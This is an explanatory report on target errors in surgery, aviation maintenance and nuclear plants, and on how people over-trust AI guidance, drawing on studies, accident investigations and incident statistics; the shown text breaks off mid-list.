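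Beginners who train with guidance may never acquire the skill themselves. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies, but the study compared only six doctors. In Nelson and colleagues' pilot, everyone took a final test without help. Participants who had trained with the outside view took paths 1.57 times as long as the ideal, and those who had followed the step-by-step guide took paths 2.75 times as long. The step-by-step group was not reliably worse than people who had never had help, so the pilot offers little sign of dependence. It suggests that people learn more from information about the workspace than from instructions about which key to press.

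### What makes people check

Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners did, but still gave the wrong answer more than half the time. Experience also seems to reduce the benefit of good guidance. The certified surgeons gained little from EUREKA, and the experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from the polyp detector. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some experienced doctors may be reluctant to make good use of such tools. If the pattern holds for physical work, a householder would gain the most from a repair assistant and also be the least likely to notice when it was wrong.

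Time pressure probably makes checking rarer, but the evidence here concerns workload. Hughes-Hallett's participants missed more when they had to count instrument movements, and surgeons and mechanics have similar demands on their attention. Having enough time to check doesn't guarantee that people will avoid bad advice. The 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes for six cases, more than 12 minutes each, and still followed it.

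Telling people how far to trust a particular output looks more promising. In a 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three cases contained serious planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy record on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating for each case, based on the average of scores from three language models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because they received both aids together, it's unclear which one helped. The rating seems the likelier cause, because a general accuracy record doesn't show a doctor which of the six answers to doubt. The rating also came from other models, so it was closer to a second opinion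 than to ChatGPT's confidence in its own answer.

A record of past errors can mislead users as well as warn them. Dratsch's radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one, and a real product that is right 99 times in 100 would give its users a much longer run of success. Users who check every suggestion will almost always find nothing wrong, and may reasonably conclude that checking is not worth the effort. Cosma and colleagues therefore recommend that training include examples of the software's false alarms and misses, so that surgeons learn what its errors look like before they meet one in an operation.

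They also want displays to distinguish structures the camera can see from those the software has inferred, and to let the surgeon hide the overlay. They advise against any "green-light" wording that implies permission to cut. GoNoGoNet, the system in the Toronto trial, uses green to mark the tissue it classifies as safe to dissect.

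## Wrong-site surgery and misidentified anatomy

Surgeons operated on the wrong knee long before software could highlight anatomy for them, and hospitals have spent more than twenty years trying to prevent such errors. Almost all of that experience comes from operations without AI, but it is still useful because trained teams made these errors, usually despite a formal checking procedure.

### Types and rates

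Wrong-site surgery is an operation on the wrong part of the correct patient, such as the left kidney when the right one is diseased. Wrong-level surgery is a form of wrong-site surgery, mainly in the spine, in which the surgeon operates on the vertebra above or below the intended one. In wrong-patient surgery, someone has an operation meant for somebody else. In wrong-procedure surgery, the correct patient has an operation other than the planned one. People also use "wrong-site surgery" loosely for all four.

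Wrong-site surgery is rare, but nobody knows exactly how rare. A 2015 research review by Hempel and colleagues found a median of about one wrong-site operation per 100,000 procedures, according to PSNet's *Wrong-site surgery, retained surgical items, and surgical fires* (2016), a US government summary. *Innovative Technology System to Prevent Wrong Site Surgery and Capture Near Misses* (Gloystein, Heiges and colleagues, 2020) cites estimates from 0.09 to 4.5 per 10,000, which would mean 683 to 34,000 cases a year in the United States.

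Even the lowest of those figures is more than five times the 127 reports that the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, received in 2024. Its *Sentinel Event Data 2024 Annual Review* (2025) classes 86 of the 127 (68%) as wrong site, and 48 of those were on the wrong side of the body. A third of the wrong-side cases were nerve blocks or injections for pain. Another 12% of the reports involved the wrong patient, 11% the wrong procedure and 9% the wrong implant, usually a lens for the eye. Nine reports concerned the wrong level, seven of them in spinal surgery. Nobody died, but 36% of the events caused severe and permanent harm.

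### Why the reports can't show a trend

| Year | Wrong-surgery reports | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 94 | 809 | 11.6% |
| 2021 | 118 | 1,208 | 9.8% |
| 2022 | 89 | 1,440 | 6.2% |
| 2023 | 112 | 1,411 | 7.9% |
| 2024 | 127 | 1,575 | 8.1% |

Reports of wrong surgeries fell in 2022, then rose in 2023 and 2024. Taylor (2025), in *Make All Surgeries the Right Ones*, mistakenly calls 2024 the third increase in a row. The bigger problem is that hospitals choose whether to report. If a hospital has eight wrong-site operations every year and reports two of them one year and four the next, its count doubles though its patients are no less safe.

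The number of wrong-surgery reports rose by about a third between 2020 and 2024, but their share of all reports fell by about a third. Reports of all kinds nearly doubled over those years, which may mean that hospitals became more willing to report. In its *Sentinel Event Data Summary*, the Joint Commission warns against concluding from the reports that surgery is getting safer or more dangerous, because they represent only a small proportion of actual events. Later counts may be even harder to compare, because the Joint Commission changed its definitions in January 2026 to match a national list of serious events (Jacobs 2026).

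NHS England (2026) recorded 403 "never events", serious incidents that proper precautions should prevent, between April 2025 and March 2026. Wrong-site surgery accounted for 166 of them, though this number may change as hospitals finish their investigations. Of the 166, only six were incisions in the wrong place, 68 were injections or nerve blocks, and 17 were procedures intended for another patient. Checks designed around the first incision may do little to prevent errors with injections given before the surgical team has gathered.

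Compulsory reporting removes one of the problems, but hospitals still have to notice and admit the error. Minnesota requires its hospitals to report these errors, and the state health department's *Adverse Health Events Chartbook* (2026) records one death and 12 serious injuries from wrong-body-part and wrong-procedure events from October 2024 to December 2025.

### The three steps of the Universal Protocol

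The Joint Commission drew up its three-part Universal Protocol in July 2003 and required every organisation it accredits to follow it from 1 July 2004, as Infection Control Today reported.

Staff confirm the patient, procedure and site when the operation is booked, at admission, whenever another caregiver takes over, and before the patient enters the operating room. The patient should be awake and take part if possible. Staff also compare the consent form, medical history, labelled scans and any implants with one another and with what the patient expects. The Joint Commission's *National Patient Safety Goals* (2024) require them to deal with any discrepancy before the procedure starts.

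Next, the person who will do the operation marks the skin at or near the site, again with the patient's help. The mark must survive skin cleaning and stay visible once the drapes are on. The original guidance, the Joint Commission's *Implementation Expectations for the Universal Protocol*, suggests initials or the word "YES" and warns that an "X" may be ambiguous, presumably because it can mean "cut here" or "not here". Some sites can't be marked, such as teeth, or a premature baby's skin, where the ink might leave a permanent tattoo. In spinal surgery a skin mark shows only the general region, so the surgeon needs X-rays during the operation to find the exact vertebra.

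The time-out comes immediately before the first cut. One designated person starts it, everyone stops other work as far as possible, and the surgeon, anaesthetist, nurses and technicians agree on the patient's identity, the surgical site and the procedure. The operation can't begin until they have settled every question. If a different surgeon then does a second procedure on the same patient, the team holds another time-out.

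### How a wrong booking passes every check

Gloystein and colleagues describe a patient who needed a right knee replacement but was booked for the left and signed a consent form for the left. The hospital was trying out StartBox, a system in which the surgeon records a spoken description of the operation while talking to the patient in the clinic. Staff could compare the booking with the recording. They raised an alert on the day of surgery, and the team confirmed that the right knee was the correct one before the operation went ahead.

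Without the recording, the booking could have gone uncorrected. The nurse at admission compares the operating list with the consent form, and both give the left knee. A patient who has signed for the left may well say yes when asked "left knee today?", particularly if both knees hurt. The surgeon, in the middle of a busy list, looks at the consent form and marks the left knee. At the time-out, the nurse reads out "left", and everyone sees the mark on the left knee and agrees.

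When four people confirm the side of an operation by reading copies of the same booking entry, they can all do their jobs conscientiously and still miss a typing error in it. If their checks were independent and each had a 90% chance of catching a wrong side, only one such error in 10,000 would get past all four. To find the error, someone has to consult a source that wasn't copied from the booking, such as the surgeon's own notes, the X-ray or the patient's answer to "which knee is it?"

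A patient's notes and images can also be wrong. Studies estimate that 20–30% of wrong-site and wrong-patient procedures originate before the patient reaches the hospital, according to Physician's Weekly. Its examples include a dictated clinic note with the wrong side, a mislabelled X-ray and two patients with similar names. Hajjaj, Zaslow and colleagues studied complaints against Canadian doctors in *Wrong-site, wrong-procedure, and retained foreign object events in out-of-hospital settings* (2025) and found similar causes in private offices and day clinics, including disorganisation and staff who hadn't properly reviewed the patient's records.

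A faulty consent form can keep a wrong-site operation out of the statistics. Minnesota defines a wrong-body-part procedure as one that is inconsistent with the patient's documented consent. Read literally, that would exclude the replacement of a healthy left knee if the patient had signed a form that mistakenly named the left.

### Whether the protocol works

There is little research on how to reduce wrong-site surgery. *Interventions for reducing wrong-site surgery* (Algie, Mahar and colleagues, 2015), a Cochrane review of the medical evidence, found only two studies good enough to include and rated both as low quality.

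One of the two studies tested training rather than the Universal Protocol. A university hospital in Taiwan trained its junior dental staff using past cases of wrong tooth extractions, and the number of mishaps dropped by about 4.5 a year. The other study followed 22,743 neurosurgery patients in Peoria, Illinois, and found significantly fewer wrong-site operations in 2005–2011 than in 1999–2004. But the rate had already been falling steeply before the protocol was introduced, for reasons nobody established, and was close to zero by then. Algie and colleagues re-analysed the yearly figures to see whether the protocol had changed the existing trend. They estimated an immediate drop of 0.078 percentage points, with a confidence interval running from a drop of 0.176 to a rise of 0.02, so the drop could be chance. The decline then flattened, as one would expect when the rate was already so low.

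Better studies would be hard to do. If the true rate is one in 100,000, researchers would need nearly five million operations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that a protocol had halved it. The lack of good evidence is therefore little reason to think either that the protocol prevents errors or that it doesn't.

Critics point to how the time-out works in practice. Physician's Weekly describes a protocol that can become a "robotic ritual", distract the team and perhaps leave the lead surgeon feeling less responsible. It also criticizes hospitals for adding secondary safety issues to the time-out. The Minnesota Hospital Association's guide, for example, describes a checklist with 22 items, including introductions, antibiotics and the risk of fire. These are all sensible things to discuss, but the team must then divide its attention between the correct side of the body and nearly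 twenty other subjects.

Defenders of the time-out can best answer the charge that it has become a ritual by pointing to the same checklist. In 2008, Minnesota's health department had a human factors researcher, a specialist in how people interact with their tools and surroundings, redesign the time-out so that each member of the team had to think. The surgeon now states the procedure from memory, which is harder to do without thinking than reading out a form. The technician who laid out the instruments then confirms which operation they are for. This should catch a surgeon who has one operation in mind and a tray set up for another. It won't help if the technician set up the tray from a faulty operating list and the surgeon is recalling the same list from ten minutes earlier.

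Defenders also argue that the protocol fails mostly when people don't follow it. The Utah Department of Health and Human Services' *Wrong Site Surgery Report* (2023) traces the state's 2022 cases to departures from the protocol, such as skipping the verification, marking the site incorrectly or "not completing an accurate timeout". In the Joint Commission's figures for 2024, the two factors that investigators named most often were staff not following policies and a missing or incomplete time-out.

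These reports of wrong-site surgery don't show that skipping steps causes errors, because they don't measure how often teams skip steps in operations that go well. Investigators who know that a team operated on the wrong side will also conclude that its time-out was inaccurate, because a time-out that confirms the wrong side is inaccurate by definition.

The StartBox trial gives somewhat better support for checking in general. In 487 orthopaedic operations, staff flagged 17 problems in the paperwork, five of which were a wrong or missing side. Nurses receiving patients on the day of surgery raised nine of the 17 alerts, and surgeons raised one. If about 1% of bookings have a problem with the side, and at most 4.5 operations in 10,000 are done at the wrong site, then ordinary hospitals must catch the great majority of such errors before the first cut. This calculation is rough, and it doesn't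 show whether staff catch the errors because of the protocol or because they are alert.

The trial provides much weaker evidence about StartBox itself. Gloystein and colleagues report no wrong-site operations in 487, but even at the highest estimated rate, only about 0.2 would be expected. They also accept that standard checks might have caught the same 17 problems. Three of the five authors have invested in the company, and a fourth is a consultant to it.

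### Cutting the wrong duct with confidence

These checks all end when the operation starts. Even with the right patient, side and procedure, the surgeon can still cut the wrong structure inside the body, where nothing is marked.

The best-studied example is bile duct injury in keyhole gallbladder surgery. The gallbladder empties through a short side branch, the cystic duct, into the main bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut. The surgeon has to cut the cystic duct and leave the main duct alone. In *Causes and Prevention of Laparoscopic Bile Duct Injuries*, Way, Stewart and colleagues (2003) analysed 252 operations in which a bile duct was injured, using X-rays, surgeons' notes and, for 22 of them, unedited video. They attributed 97% of cases primarily to a visual illusion and 3% to poor technique.

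In the most common type, 61% of the total, the surgeon deliberately cut through the main duct, mistaking it for the cystic duct. Way and colleagues used the recordings to work out how this happened. Bands of tissue hold the neck of the gallbladder against the main duct, hiding the cystic duct. When the surgical team pulls on the gallbladder to get a better view, the main duct stands out and seems to run straight into the gallbladder's base, as the cystic duct normally does. In six of the recorded operations, the team pulled towards the patient's head instead of out to the side, which lined up the two ducts and strengthened the illusion. As the surgeon clears tissue away from the main duct, it looks even more like the cystic duct, because it now moves with the gallbladder. The surgeon then clips and cuts it, often very neatly.

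Surgeons rarely notice the mistake, even when what they see next should reveal it. While separating the gallbladder from the liver, the surgeon may come across the upper end of the duct they have just cut and take it for a harmless "accessory" duct. In seven of the recorded operations, the surgeon went on to clip the artery that supplies the right side of the liver. Way and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against a judgement one has already made. In 188 of the 252 operations (75%), the surgeon finished without suspecting an injury. Surgeons recognised the other 64 injuries during the operation, but only 15 of them early enough to limit the damage.

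A technical check did not always help. Surgeons can inject dye into the ducts and take an X-ray, called a cholangiogram, to see where the dye goes. In 43 of these operations, a routine cholangiogram showed that something was wrong, for example because no dye had reached the ducts in the liver, but the surgeon read it correctly in only nine. When surgeons ordered the test because they already suspected an injury, they found it in 17 of 18 cases. Some of that gap must be because the suspicious surgeons had other clues, but surgeons who were sure of the anatomy mostly missed abnormalities that were visible in the routine images.

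The 97% figure should be read with some caution, because it depends partly on how Way and colleagues defined misperception. They counted injuries in which the surgeon cut a duct believing it to be another one, but also injuries in which the surgeon damaged an unseen duct while believing it to be a safe distance away. A stricter reader might call some of the latter careless dissection. The patients had also been referred to the team for evaluation or treatment, so the sample may not be typical of all bile duct injuries. The central claim is better supported than the exact figure, because the recordings show competent surgeons, losing little blood, deliberately cutting a duct they had misidentified.

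Way and colleagues think keyhole surgery encourages the illusion mainly because the surgeon can no longer feel the tissue between finger and thumb. Software that colours in the ducts doesn't restore touch, and it works from the same picture, in which the cystic duct is hidden.

### The critical view of safety

Knowing about an illusion doesn't make it go away, so telling surgeons to look harder wouldn't do much. In 1995 the surgeon Steven Strasberg proposed a different approach, the critical view of safety, which is the main outcome in the Toronto trial of GoNoGoNet.

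The requirement that only two structures enter the gallbladder is effective against the illusion because the main duct continues up to the liver. Appearance alone can't reveal the mistake, because under the illusion the main duct also looks like the cystic duct. A surgeon who has mistaken the main duct for the cystic duct is working on the wrong side of it and hasn't cleared the triangle of tissue between the gallbladder, its duct and the liver, as the critical view requires. Clearing that tissue would tend to uncover the real cystic duct or show the supposed one running past the gallbladder. *Surgical Repair of Bile Duct Injuries Due to Cholecystectomy* describes this as confirming that the structures enter the gallbladder wall and not the liver.

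Most professional societies endorse the critical view of safety, but the evidence that it prevents injuries is indirect. The Slovenian paper cites one failure in 300 operations. If "failure" means a bile duct injury, that is about 0.33%, no better than the 0.15–0.36% that Cosma and colleagues give for major injuries in keyhole gallbladder surgery generally. *When Critical View of Safety Fails* puts the rate of main duct injuries at 0.3–0.7%, still about three times the rate in open surgery, despite the critical view and better training and equipment. One explanation is that surgeons don't always achieve the critical view. According to the Slovenian paper, about 20% of surgeons accept its principles but struggle to meet all three conditions.

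*Analysis of Failure to Achieve the Critical View of Safety (CVS)* reports that the view is unattainable in around 10% of operations, and treats failure after a reasonable attempt as a sign that the operation is difficult. The surgeon then has to change the plan, for instance by switching to open surgery or leaving part of the gallbladder behind. Changing the plan does not necessarily correct an earlier mistake about the anatomy. In 33 of Way's cases, the surgeon switched to open surgery because the view was poor, but discovered the injury in only six of them.

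## Maintenance work done on the wrong part

A surgeon usually both finds the target and cuts it. In maintenance, one person often knows which part to work on and another does the work, much as a guidance system directs its user. The closest human precedent for guided work is an accident at Heathrow Airport on 18 June 2021, in which one mechanic pointed to a hole in the nose gear of a Boeing 787 and a colleague put a locking pin into the hole beside it.

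### A pin in the next hole

According to Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2022), British Airways was preparing the aircraft for a cargo flight to Frankfurt, and the lead engineer had found three fault messages about the nose gear doors. He didn't have time to fix the faults before departure, but the airline could postpone the repair if the doors still worked when somebody moved the landing gear lever to "up" and back to "down". The team first had to put locking pins in the landing gear to stop the wheels from folding up during this test.

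A hinged link braces the nose leg to keep it down, and the leg can fold only when the link bends. A pin in the correct hole stops the link from bending, but a pin in the hole just in front of it, which is the hollow centre of the hinge, does not.

The lead engineer stayed on the flight deck and asked a mechanic to put the pins in. The mechanic normally worked on cabins and seats and had never pinned a 787, so a more experienced colleague went with him. Mechanics usually need a small set of steps to reach the nose gear hole. The experienced mechanic couldn't see any nearby, but the cabin mechanic was tall enough to reach it without them. They crouched beside the wheel bay and looked up, and the experienced mechanic pointed to the hole. Then he moved back to give his colleague room.

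He checked the result in several ways. He heard the pin click, then looked up and saw that it was in, without consciously checking which hole it was in. He pulled the warning flag that hung from the pin, and the pin held. After he had fitted the four main gear pins himself, the two mechanics went back to the flight deck and told the lead engineer that the "pins were in". Back outside, the experienced mechanic was asked one last time over a headset to confirm that the pins were fitted. He saw all five flags, one under the nose and two at each main leg, and confirmed that the team was ready. The lead engineer then moved the lever to "up".

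The nose gear folded and the front of the aircraft dropped to the ground. The impact wrecked a cabin door, damaged both engine cowlings, and slightly injured the co-pilot and a cargo loader.

### Checks that pass in either hole

The pin clicks similarly in both holes, and the AAIB found that friction in the wrong hole is enough to hold it when somebody tugs the flag. The mechanics correctly reported that the pins were in. The answer over the headset was also correct, because the lead engineer had asked whether the pins were fitted, not where. The flag hangs from the pin, so it is visible under the nose whichever hole the pin is in.

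The flag is there to prevent a different error, which is forgetting to take the pin out before the flight. *An Overview of Human Factors in Aviation Maintenance* (Hobbs, 2008) gives pins left in place as an example of a simple error that sends aircraft back to the gate. Five visible flags are good evidence that five pins need to be removed.

Only looking up could have revealed the error, since the holes are in different places. But the AAIB's investigators saw no strong visual difference between a pin in one hole and a pin in the other, and thought a person would be unlikely to notice the error without looking for it. The experienced mechanic had no reason to look for it, because he didn't have the danger in mind.

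The checks would have caught execution errors. A badly seated pin might have come away in his hand, and four flags instead of five would have meant a forgotten pin. But putting the pin in the wrong hole was a target error, so passing every check should hardly have raised anyone's confidence that the hole was right.

The cabin mechanic could have made a better check before the click by touching a hole with the tip of the pin and asking "this one?", much as the Lego builders held a block over its place and waited. But the wheel bay is too cramped for two people to look at the hole together, and by the time he reached up, the only person who knew the answer had moved out of the way. The lead engineer, the only one of the three licensed to certify work on a 787, was on the flight deck and never saw the pin.

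### A trap that Boeing knew about

The nose gear had no markings to tell the two holes apart. Even in daylight, a mechanic needed a torch to see the area properly. The 787 is the only Boeing aircraft with the two holes side by side, so mechanics would not have learned to be careful from working on other types.

The manual has pictures of the pin in the correct and incorrect holes, but the mechanics couldn't view them on their tablets. British Airways had provided the tablets for reading manuals but hadn't installed the 787 manuals. The lead engineer had the manual on his laptop, which he was using on the flight deck. He and the experienced mechanic both felt they knew the job well enough to do it without the manual, which is understandable when the instructions for fitting a few pins are 12 pages long.

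Everyone on the team had also signed for a notice that warned about this error, but none of them remembered it until someone reminded them after the accident. The cabin mechanic had signed for it more than five months earlier, in a batch of about 40 notices, and the software counted a notice as read as soon as someone opened it. In 2020 the airline published 219 such notices, up to 182 of which applied to the maintenance team.

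The notice was a stopgap for a repair that the airline hadn't yet made. By 2018 Boeing knew of two other 787s, the second at one of its own facilities, whose nose gear had folded on the ground because a pin was in the wrong hole. Boeing warned airlines in March 2018, later suggested filling the wrong hole with sealant, and in March 2019 published instructions for a permanent insert. The US aviation regulator then made the insert compulsory, but gave airlines until January 2023 to fit it, almost five years after Boeing's first warning.

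British Airways planned to use most of that time. Its engineers considered whether the open hole could endanger a flight and decided that it couldn't. They gave too little weight to the risk to people working around a parked aircraft, even though the regulator's order mentioned serious injuries. The airline then postponed the work during the pandemic to save money. According to the AAIB, the consequences could have been much more severe if passengers had been boarding.

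After the accident, British Airways fitted the insert to all its 787s, put the manuals on the tablets, and bought software that makes staff display every page of a notice before signing. The insert is a physical barrier, so it works even if the mechanic forgets the notice, can't see the hole and misunderstands the person pointing. The other two measures help only people who stop to look something up or remember what they read.

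An AI assistant could have helped by showing the manual's pictures of the two holes just as the cabin mechanic reached up. The AAIB thinks the pictures might have reminded both men of the notice. But an assistant could also have led to the same accident. A spoken instruction to "put the pin in the hole above you" fits both holes, and an overlay that was off by the distance between them would have marked the wrong one. Software that then listened for a click, asked whether the pin was in, or looked for a flag in a photo from the ground would have moved on to the landing gear lever, just as the lead engineer did. A photo could have shown which hole the pin was in only if it included both holes, in good light, with the mechanic's hands out of the way.

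### The right work on the wrong aircraft

On the night before 24 May 2013, two British Airways technicians at Heathrow finished a job properly on the wrong aircraft. AAIB's *Report on the accident to Airbus A319-131, G-EUOE* (2015) describes how they began it on an A319 registered G-EUOE. The generator on each engine needed oil, but the technicians had no oil gun in their van, so they lowered the doors covering the front part of each engine, left them unlatched, and planned to come back.

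About three hours later, the technician in the leading van drove past G-EUOE to a similar aircraft a few stands further on. This was G-EUXI, an A321 that the pair had also worked on that night. His colleague followed in a second van, so they couldn't talk about where they were going. Neither checked the registration.

Two signs should have alerted the technicians to their error. They had left the engine doors open but found them closed and latched. They thought this strange but decided that somebody else must have closed them, as had happened to one of them recently. When they opened the doors, the oil levels, which had been low, were fine. They reasoned that oil had drained back into the generators as the engines cooled. The surgeons in Way and colleagues' study similarly explained away a cut bile duct.

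The technicians closed and latched the doors, then checked each other's latches, as the airline's procedure required. The latches were secure, but the check could not show which aircraft they belonged to. Back in the crew room, the technicians told colleagues about the closed doors and the rising oil, and nobody asked whether they had been at the right aircraft.

In the morning, G-EUOE took off with the doors on both engines unlatched, which the co-pilot and the tug driver had both missed during their inspections. The doors tore off, and a piece of one punctured a fuel pipe. The right engine caught fire as the crew returned to Heathrow. They landed safely and evacuated the passengers on the emergency slides.

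The human factors specialist who advised the investigators classed the drive to the wrong aircraft as a slip, because the technicians meant to return to G-EUOE but acted on habit. Fatigue may have contributed. The specialist estimated from their overtime records that each had about a two-in-five chance of being very sleepy. What they did after parking looks more like a mistake in Reason's sense, because they noticed evidence that they were at the wrong aircraft and explained it away.

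All five maintenance workers the investigators interviewed had experience of such mix-ups, but the airline's reporting system had no reports of them. People usually noticed the mistake when they went to sign the aircraft's technical log and saw the wrong registration. That night, staff had already taken G-EUXI's log to an office for routine paperwork, which removed the check most likely to expose the error. British Airways now keeps the logs on board and puts a red card with the registration on the flight deck during maintenance.

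The AAIB also looked at how well instructions had worked against unlatched doors in general. After earlier safety measures, the rate of door losses on Airbus's A320 family fell from one in 1.28 million flights to one in 2.42 million. But the fleet had grown so much that more than twice as many losses had happened after the measures as before them. The AAIB therefore recommended a built-in warning for unlatched doors.

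An AI assistant should be good at catching this kind of error. It could compare the registration painted on the aircraft and a phone's approximate location with the record of the unfinished job on G-EUOE. But an assistant that relied on the technicians to tell it which aircraft they were at would have done no better than their colleagues. It would have found the oil at the correct level and eight latches fastened, and closed the job. If the technicians had asked whether oil can drain back as an engine cools, a chatbot might well have agreed that it can.

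### The wrong reactor and the wrong train

This problem is especially difficult in nuclear power stations because they deliberately duplicate equipment. Many have two or more reactors of the same design, called units. Each unit has redundant safety systems, called trains, so that one can take over if another fails. An operator who shuts down the working train while the other is out for repair can leave the unit without either.

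At Turkey Point in Florida in April 1983, an operator meant to close certain steam valves and instead closed the ones that supplied the backup feedwater pumps the plant was relying on. Staff then checked the valves incorrectly for five more days. *An Investigation of the Contributors to Wrong Unit or Wrong Train Events* (Persinko and Ramey-Smith, 1986) explains that an operator had looked at the locks on the valves instead of their positions. A lock shows that someone has secured a valve, but not whether it is open or shut. The operator had also worked 16 days without a day off.

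Persinko and Ramey-Smith of the US nuclear regulator visited ten sites to study 35 such events. They interviewed staff, often including the person who had made the error, walked through the plant, and then judged what had contributed to each event.

| Contributor | Events it played a part in | Events where it was the main one |
|---|---|---|
| Poor labelling | 19 | 11 |
| Lack of training or experience | 15 | 5 |
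| Poor procedures | 13 | 5 |
| Physical stress, such as fatigue or heat | 9 | 1 |
| Poor communication | 6 | 3 |
| Fixed expectations ("mind set") | 6 | 4 |
| Layout or equipment design | 6 | 4 |
| Being rushed | 4 | 0 |

The first column adds up to more than 35 because most events had several contributors. It is plausible that labels rank first, since the team found components in one plant identified with duct tape and marker pen. But the study didn't measure how often people worked correctly on badly labelled equipment, so it can't show how many errors better labels would prevent.

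Some errors happened despite good labels. *Human Error in Events Involving Wrong Unit or Wrong Train* (Heltemes, 1984) describes an operator at the Zion plant in Illinois who disconnected the wrong breaker and shut down a reactor running at full power. According to the plant, the breakers were clearly marked, the room was well lit and the operator knew the procedure. At Bugey in France, a technician had to walk through Unit 2's electrical rooms to reach Unit 3's. He stopped in Unit 2 and did the work there, although the equipment was marked with the unit number. The French investigators concluded that a moment of inattention was the most likely cause. The plant still decided to paint the doors of the two units different colours.

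A second person doesn't always catch the mistake either. At LaSalle, another Illinois plant, an electrician connected a temporary wire in a panel belonging to the wrong unit. The operator who verified the connection had been standing beside the electrician, and the error came to light only a month later, when a safety system failed to start. An operator who had found the panel alone, from the written instruction, would have been a more independent check, because two people who go to the wrong panel together share the same wrong belief about where they are.

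The most useful of Heltemes's cases for thinking about AI is one where the workers did exactly as they were told. In September 1983, staff at the Trojan plant in Oregon had to isolate a pump in the A train for repair. The written order correctly called for cutting the power to that pump, but it also called for closing the valves of the B train's pump. Following it left the plant without either pump for about three hours. The workers who closed the valves had no reason to notice anything wrong. A maintenance worker who came to repair the A pump found the error by comparing the order with the pump itself before opening it up.

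AI assistants could help with some of these errors, particularly those that involve look-alike labels or long walks between rooms. In 1986, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania was already putting bar codes on its valves so that operators could use a handheld reader to confirm they had the right one. A phone camera can now read ordinary labels too. Neither method would have caught the Trojan error, because the valve matched the faulty order.

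Persinko and Ramey-Smith also found that when staff had to copy out or generate a list of valve or switch numbers each time they used a procedure, they sometimes wrote down the wrong ones. Some plants solved this by printing the lists in advance. An assistant that assembles the list from drawings for each job brings back the step those plants removed. It may make fewer copying errors than a tired operator, but somebody still has to check each new list.

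*Occurrence of Events Involving Wrong Unit/Wrong Train/Wrong Component* (Black, 1987) added 28 of these events to the regulator's earlier total of 220, bringing the count for 1981 to 1986 to 248. NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-25* (1987) reports that the rate per reactor had not changed substantially, despite earlier warnings to the industry. It describes an operator at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland who closed a Unit 2 valve instead of the corresponding valve in Unit 1, which sent about 4,000 gallons of water containing boric acid into the Unit 1 reactor building. NRC closed the issue in 1988 without new requirements, relying instead on its existing inspections and the industry's own reviews (*Human Error in Events Involving Wrong Unit or Wrong Train*).

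### Why putting things back is harder

In the book chapter *Human Performance Problems in Maintenance*, James Reason and the psychologist Alan Hobbs use a bolt with eight labelled nuts to explain a different and more common kind of maintenance error. The nuts can come off in only one order, and each one removed exposes the next, so the mechanic doesn't need to remember anything. But the nuts can go back on in 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 40,320 orders, not counting the ways of leaving a nut off, and only one is right. The mechanic has to remember that order or look it up.

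Omissions are the largest group of errors in the best-known count. The textbook *Human Reliability, Error, and Human Factors in Engineering Maintenance* (2009) reports a study of 122 maintenance errors at a major airline over three years. Omissions made up 56%, wrong installations 30%, wrong parts 8% and other errors 6%. *Error due to Individual Practices and Habits* (2019) attributes the analysis to Reason. A breakdown in AVweb's *Why Mechanics Make Mistakes* also consists mostly of omissions, including unfinished fasteners (22%), items left locked or pins not removed (13%), and missing spacers and washers (10%).

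These counts don't show how common target errors are. Neither list has a category for work done on the wrong aircraft. An investigator who saw only G-EUOE's engines would probably have filed the case under unfinished fasteners, because the latches were open. The pin in the 787 could count as a wrong installation, like a part fitted backwards. The mix-ups that British Airways staff described to the AAIB would not have appeared in any count, because nobody had reported them.

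An AI assistant can probably help more with omissions than with target errors. It doesn't get tired or lose its place in a list of steps when the user goes to fetch an oil gun, and RegulAR has already shown that software can notice some skipped steps from video. Hobbs's review distinguishes familiar, scheduled jobs, where experienced staff rarely lack knowledge and their errors tend to be absent-minded, from unscheduled repairs, which can demand diagnosis and deep knowledge of the system. On the familiar jobs, a well-timed reminder is therefore worth more than an explanation, while a mechanic doing an unscheduled repair may want the manual explained.

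A wrong list, however, affects every job that uses it. Hobbs recounts how an Eastern Airlines jet took off from Miami in 1983 after maintenance staff had refitted an oil-system part without its rubber sealing rings on all three engines, and all three leaked oil. The crew shut down one engine, the other two failed, and the aircraft was down to about 4,000 feet before they restarted the first. Extra engines don't protect against an omission repeated on all of them. If a guidance system's instructions left out the rings, the same omission could spread across an entire fleet overnight.

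### Looking past the person with the spanner

Reason and Hobbs argue that errors like these come from traps in the work more than from careless people. In 1997 Hobbs collected accounts of 86 aircraft maintenance incidents, and the people who described them said that more than half had happened before. The 787's two holes fit this idea well. Different people made the same error at least three times, including once on Boeing's premises. A small insert that filled the hole then made the error impossible.

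Boeing built its investigation method, the Maintenance Error Decision Aid (MEDA), on the same idea, developing it with airlines in the 1990s. An investigator interviews the person who made the error and uses a form to record the event, the error that led to it, the factors that contributed, and ways to prevent a repeat. The factors include confusing manuals, aircraft design, poor lighting, lack of knowledge and bad communication. MEDA is based on the assumption that mechanics don't make these errors on purpose and that their managers control most of the conditions behind them. In the Heathrow case, the event was the collapse of the nose gear and the error was putting a pin in the wrong location. Nearly every type of factor on the form would apply.

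In seven of the 13 events at American nuclear plants in Heltemes's memo, the only corrective action listed was to counsel the staff involved. Many of the people Persinko and Ramey-Smith interviewed thought that wrong-unit errors just happened and that little could be done about them.

Like the nuclear study, a MEDA form can't show how often the same factors are present when nothing goes wrong. But it at least leads investigators to the weakness that allowed the error, whereas counselling a mechanic leaves that weakness in place for the next one.

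Boeing designed its Maintenance Error Decision Aid (MEDA) when mechanics got their information from manuals or colleagues, both of which an investigator could consult afterwards. A guidance system may produce an instruction once, for one user, from one camera image. Unless the system saves the image, the instruction and the user's reply, an investigator would learn only that a mechanic had put a pin in the wrong hole.

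## How to confirm the physical target before acting

At Heathrow, the click of the pin and the tug on its flag were almost worthless as evidence about which hole the pin was in. Three numbers determine what any check of this kind is worth:

- p is the chance that the target is wrong before anyone checks.
- b is the chance that a wrong target passes the check.
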